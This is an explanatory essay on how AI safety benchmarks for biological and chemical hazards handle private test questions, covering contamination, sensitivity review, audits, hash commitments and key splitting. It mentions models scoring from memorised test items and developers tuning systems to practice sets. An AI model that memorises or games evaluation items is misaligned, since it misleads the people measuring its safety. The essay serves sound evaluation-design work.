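Hashmarks doesn't seem to have been widely adopted. BioTIER, BioDisclose, AILuminate, Gray Swan and SciHazard handle their questions differently. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* proposes another way to publish a test without fully disclosing the answers, but its purpose is to keep the answers out of AI training data.

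### Two reasons for secrecy

A test may be kept private even if its questions are harmless, because a model that has seen them during training can get a high score from memory, a problem known as contamination. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) keeps its harmless mathematics problems strictly private for this reason, and developers submit their models to a controlled evaluation service.

A project should say whether it is keeping questions secret for safety or to prevent contamination, because the two reasons call for different rules. If the concern is safety, the project can share the questions with an AI company that has good security, but AI companies are the main group that should not see questions withheld to prevent contamination. After a leak, a project worried about contamination can write new questions and publish the old ones, but leaked hazardous information may stay dangerous for years.

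The reason for keeping questions private also determines what the project can show outsiders. If it only wants to keep them out of training data, it can publish a random sample to show what the rest are like. If the questions were excluded because they are hazardous, a random sample would probably contain hazardous material, and a sample chosen for safety would misrepresent the rest. Many private sets on dangerous subjects need to be kept both out of training data and away from people who might misuse them.

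### What five projects do

AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests in 12 categories, including one for weapons of mass destruction. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, both drawn at random from the same pool. Anyone can download 10% of the practice set (about 1,200 prompts), and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential so that developers can't tune their systems to it, and has reserve prompts to rotate in. If a system does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice set.

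The testing company Gray Swan publishes results for each model but keeps the test items private "so they stay out of training data", according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026 the tracker listed 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often people can trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Keeping those test items private probably also improves safety, because a trick that works in the test might also work for an attacker. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run them and publish the results, so readers have to trust one company at every stage.

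BioTIER's data are available on reasonable request to organisations "with a track record in AI safety research". Marshall and colleagues also kept back a separate set of prompts to help detect whether a developer has trained a model on the shared ones. Most models failed on one high-risk theme, which they identify only as "CA-1" to avoid pointing attackers to it. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER, although Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no role in writing the prompts or analysing the results.

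A public tracker shows BioTIER's scores. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in one week Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of the prompts a model should answer to answering 56.7%, while still refusing almost all of the dangerous ones. A few days later, Anthropic reported that it had continued to reduce mistaken blocks by its safety filters. Readers who can't see the prompts can at least check that the two accounts agree.

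Under the BioDisclose policy set out by Zhu and colleagues, the public gets the scoring rules, the code, and scenario descriptions with placeholders for sensitive details. Researchers who want the full text have to explain their purpose, institution and plans for handling the data. Approved users should agree not to redistribute the text, and they may receive only the part they need. Conceptual answers that models gave during testing are generally public after a routine check, while detailed answers may need redaction and complete procedures stay out of the public release. Zhu and colleagues can publish the graders' labels without the answers, which lets outsiders repeat the statistics but not judge whether a label was right.

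Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) are much more open with *SciHazard*. They say they publicly release all 2,400 of their harmful questions, along with 600 harmless ones, to support "reproducibility and independent auditing". Experts checked the source material for correctness, relevance and duplication, and people inspected every question for specificity, accuracy and duplication. These checks were for quality, and the paper describes no review of whether each question was safe to publish. More specific harmful questions may also be more dangerous. The researchers had AI models grade the severity of every question on a five-point scale, and they could have used those grades to withhold the most severe ones.

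Li, Xiong and colleagues defend the release by saying that they used only publicly accessible knowledge and that the work "merely aggregates" it. But their own scoring system can give a model's answer a high risk rating for combining scattered public facts into a workable plan, even if each fact is easy to find. The questions are open-ended and reveal less than they would with marked answers, so the release may do little harm. Without a sensitivity review, however, the researchers have little evidence that this is true of all 2,400 questions.

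### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't find their faults. Researchers found that models could answer 405 of WMDP's biology questions from the answer options alone, a fault that nobody outside the project could have found if the questions had been private.

Companies also use private tests as evidence about whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* objects that readers can't tell what the test requires, such as whether the questions simply ask for facts. With only 33 questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The same paper argues that publishing a single example question would give outsiders valuable insight while preserving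 many of the benefits of privacy. That example would also need a sensitivity review, and the question most likely to pass might be the least typical of the test.

An outside auditor could read the whole set, check the marked answers, look for shortcuts and repeat some of the tests. The auditor should choose which questions and results to examine, because the project's staff could otherwise show only their best work. This is probably the most useful remedy, but it costs money, adds another person who could leak the material, and requires readers to trust the auditor's judgement.

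The auditor also has to know that the project hasn't changed the questions since the test. *GUIGuard-Bench* recommends tying each private result to fixed versions of the data, code and instructions. The guild could go further by adding a long random string to its private file and publishing a single hash of the whole file before testing any models. It would be practically impossible to work out the file's contents by hashing guesses, which could work for one short answer. The auditor could later hash the file again to confirm that it hadn't changed.

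Summary statistics take less work than an audit and reveal less about the private questions. The guild could publish the number of private questions, how models score when they see only the answer options, and how often the reviewers agreed. Readers could then spot some problems, such as a set that is too small or answers that are too easy to guess. They couldn't spot a wrong answer key, and they would still have to rely on the guild's calculations.

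Having several custodians reduces the need to trust one organisation, but giving each of them a full copy makes leaks more likely. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent. With three full copies, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5.9%. The guild could instead encrypt the file and split the key into three parts, any two of which unlock it. A thief would need parts from two custodians, and the chance of both leaking in the same year is about 0.12%. The guild could still open the file if one custodian closed down or lost its part. However, splitting the key protects the file only in storage, because someone has to unlock it for every test.

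Even with all these remedies, far fewer people see a private test than a published one, so a private set works best as a supplement to a public one. *GUIGuard-Bench* uses its private set this way and recommends reporting the public and private scores separately. An outside audit matters much more if a company relies on a private test alone to justify releasing a model, because others have no public questions to check.
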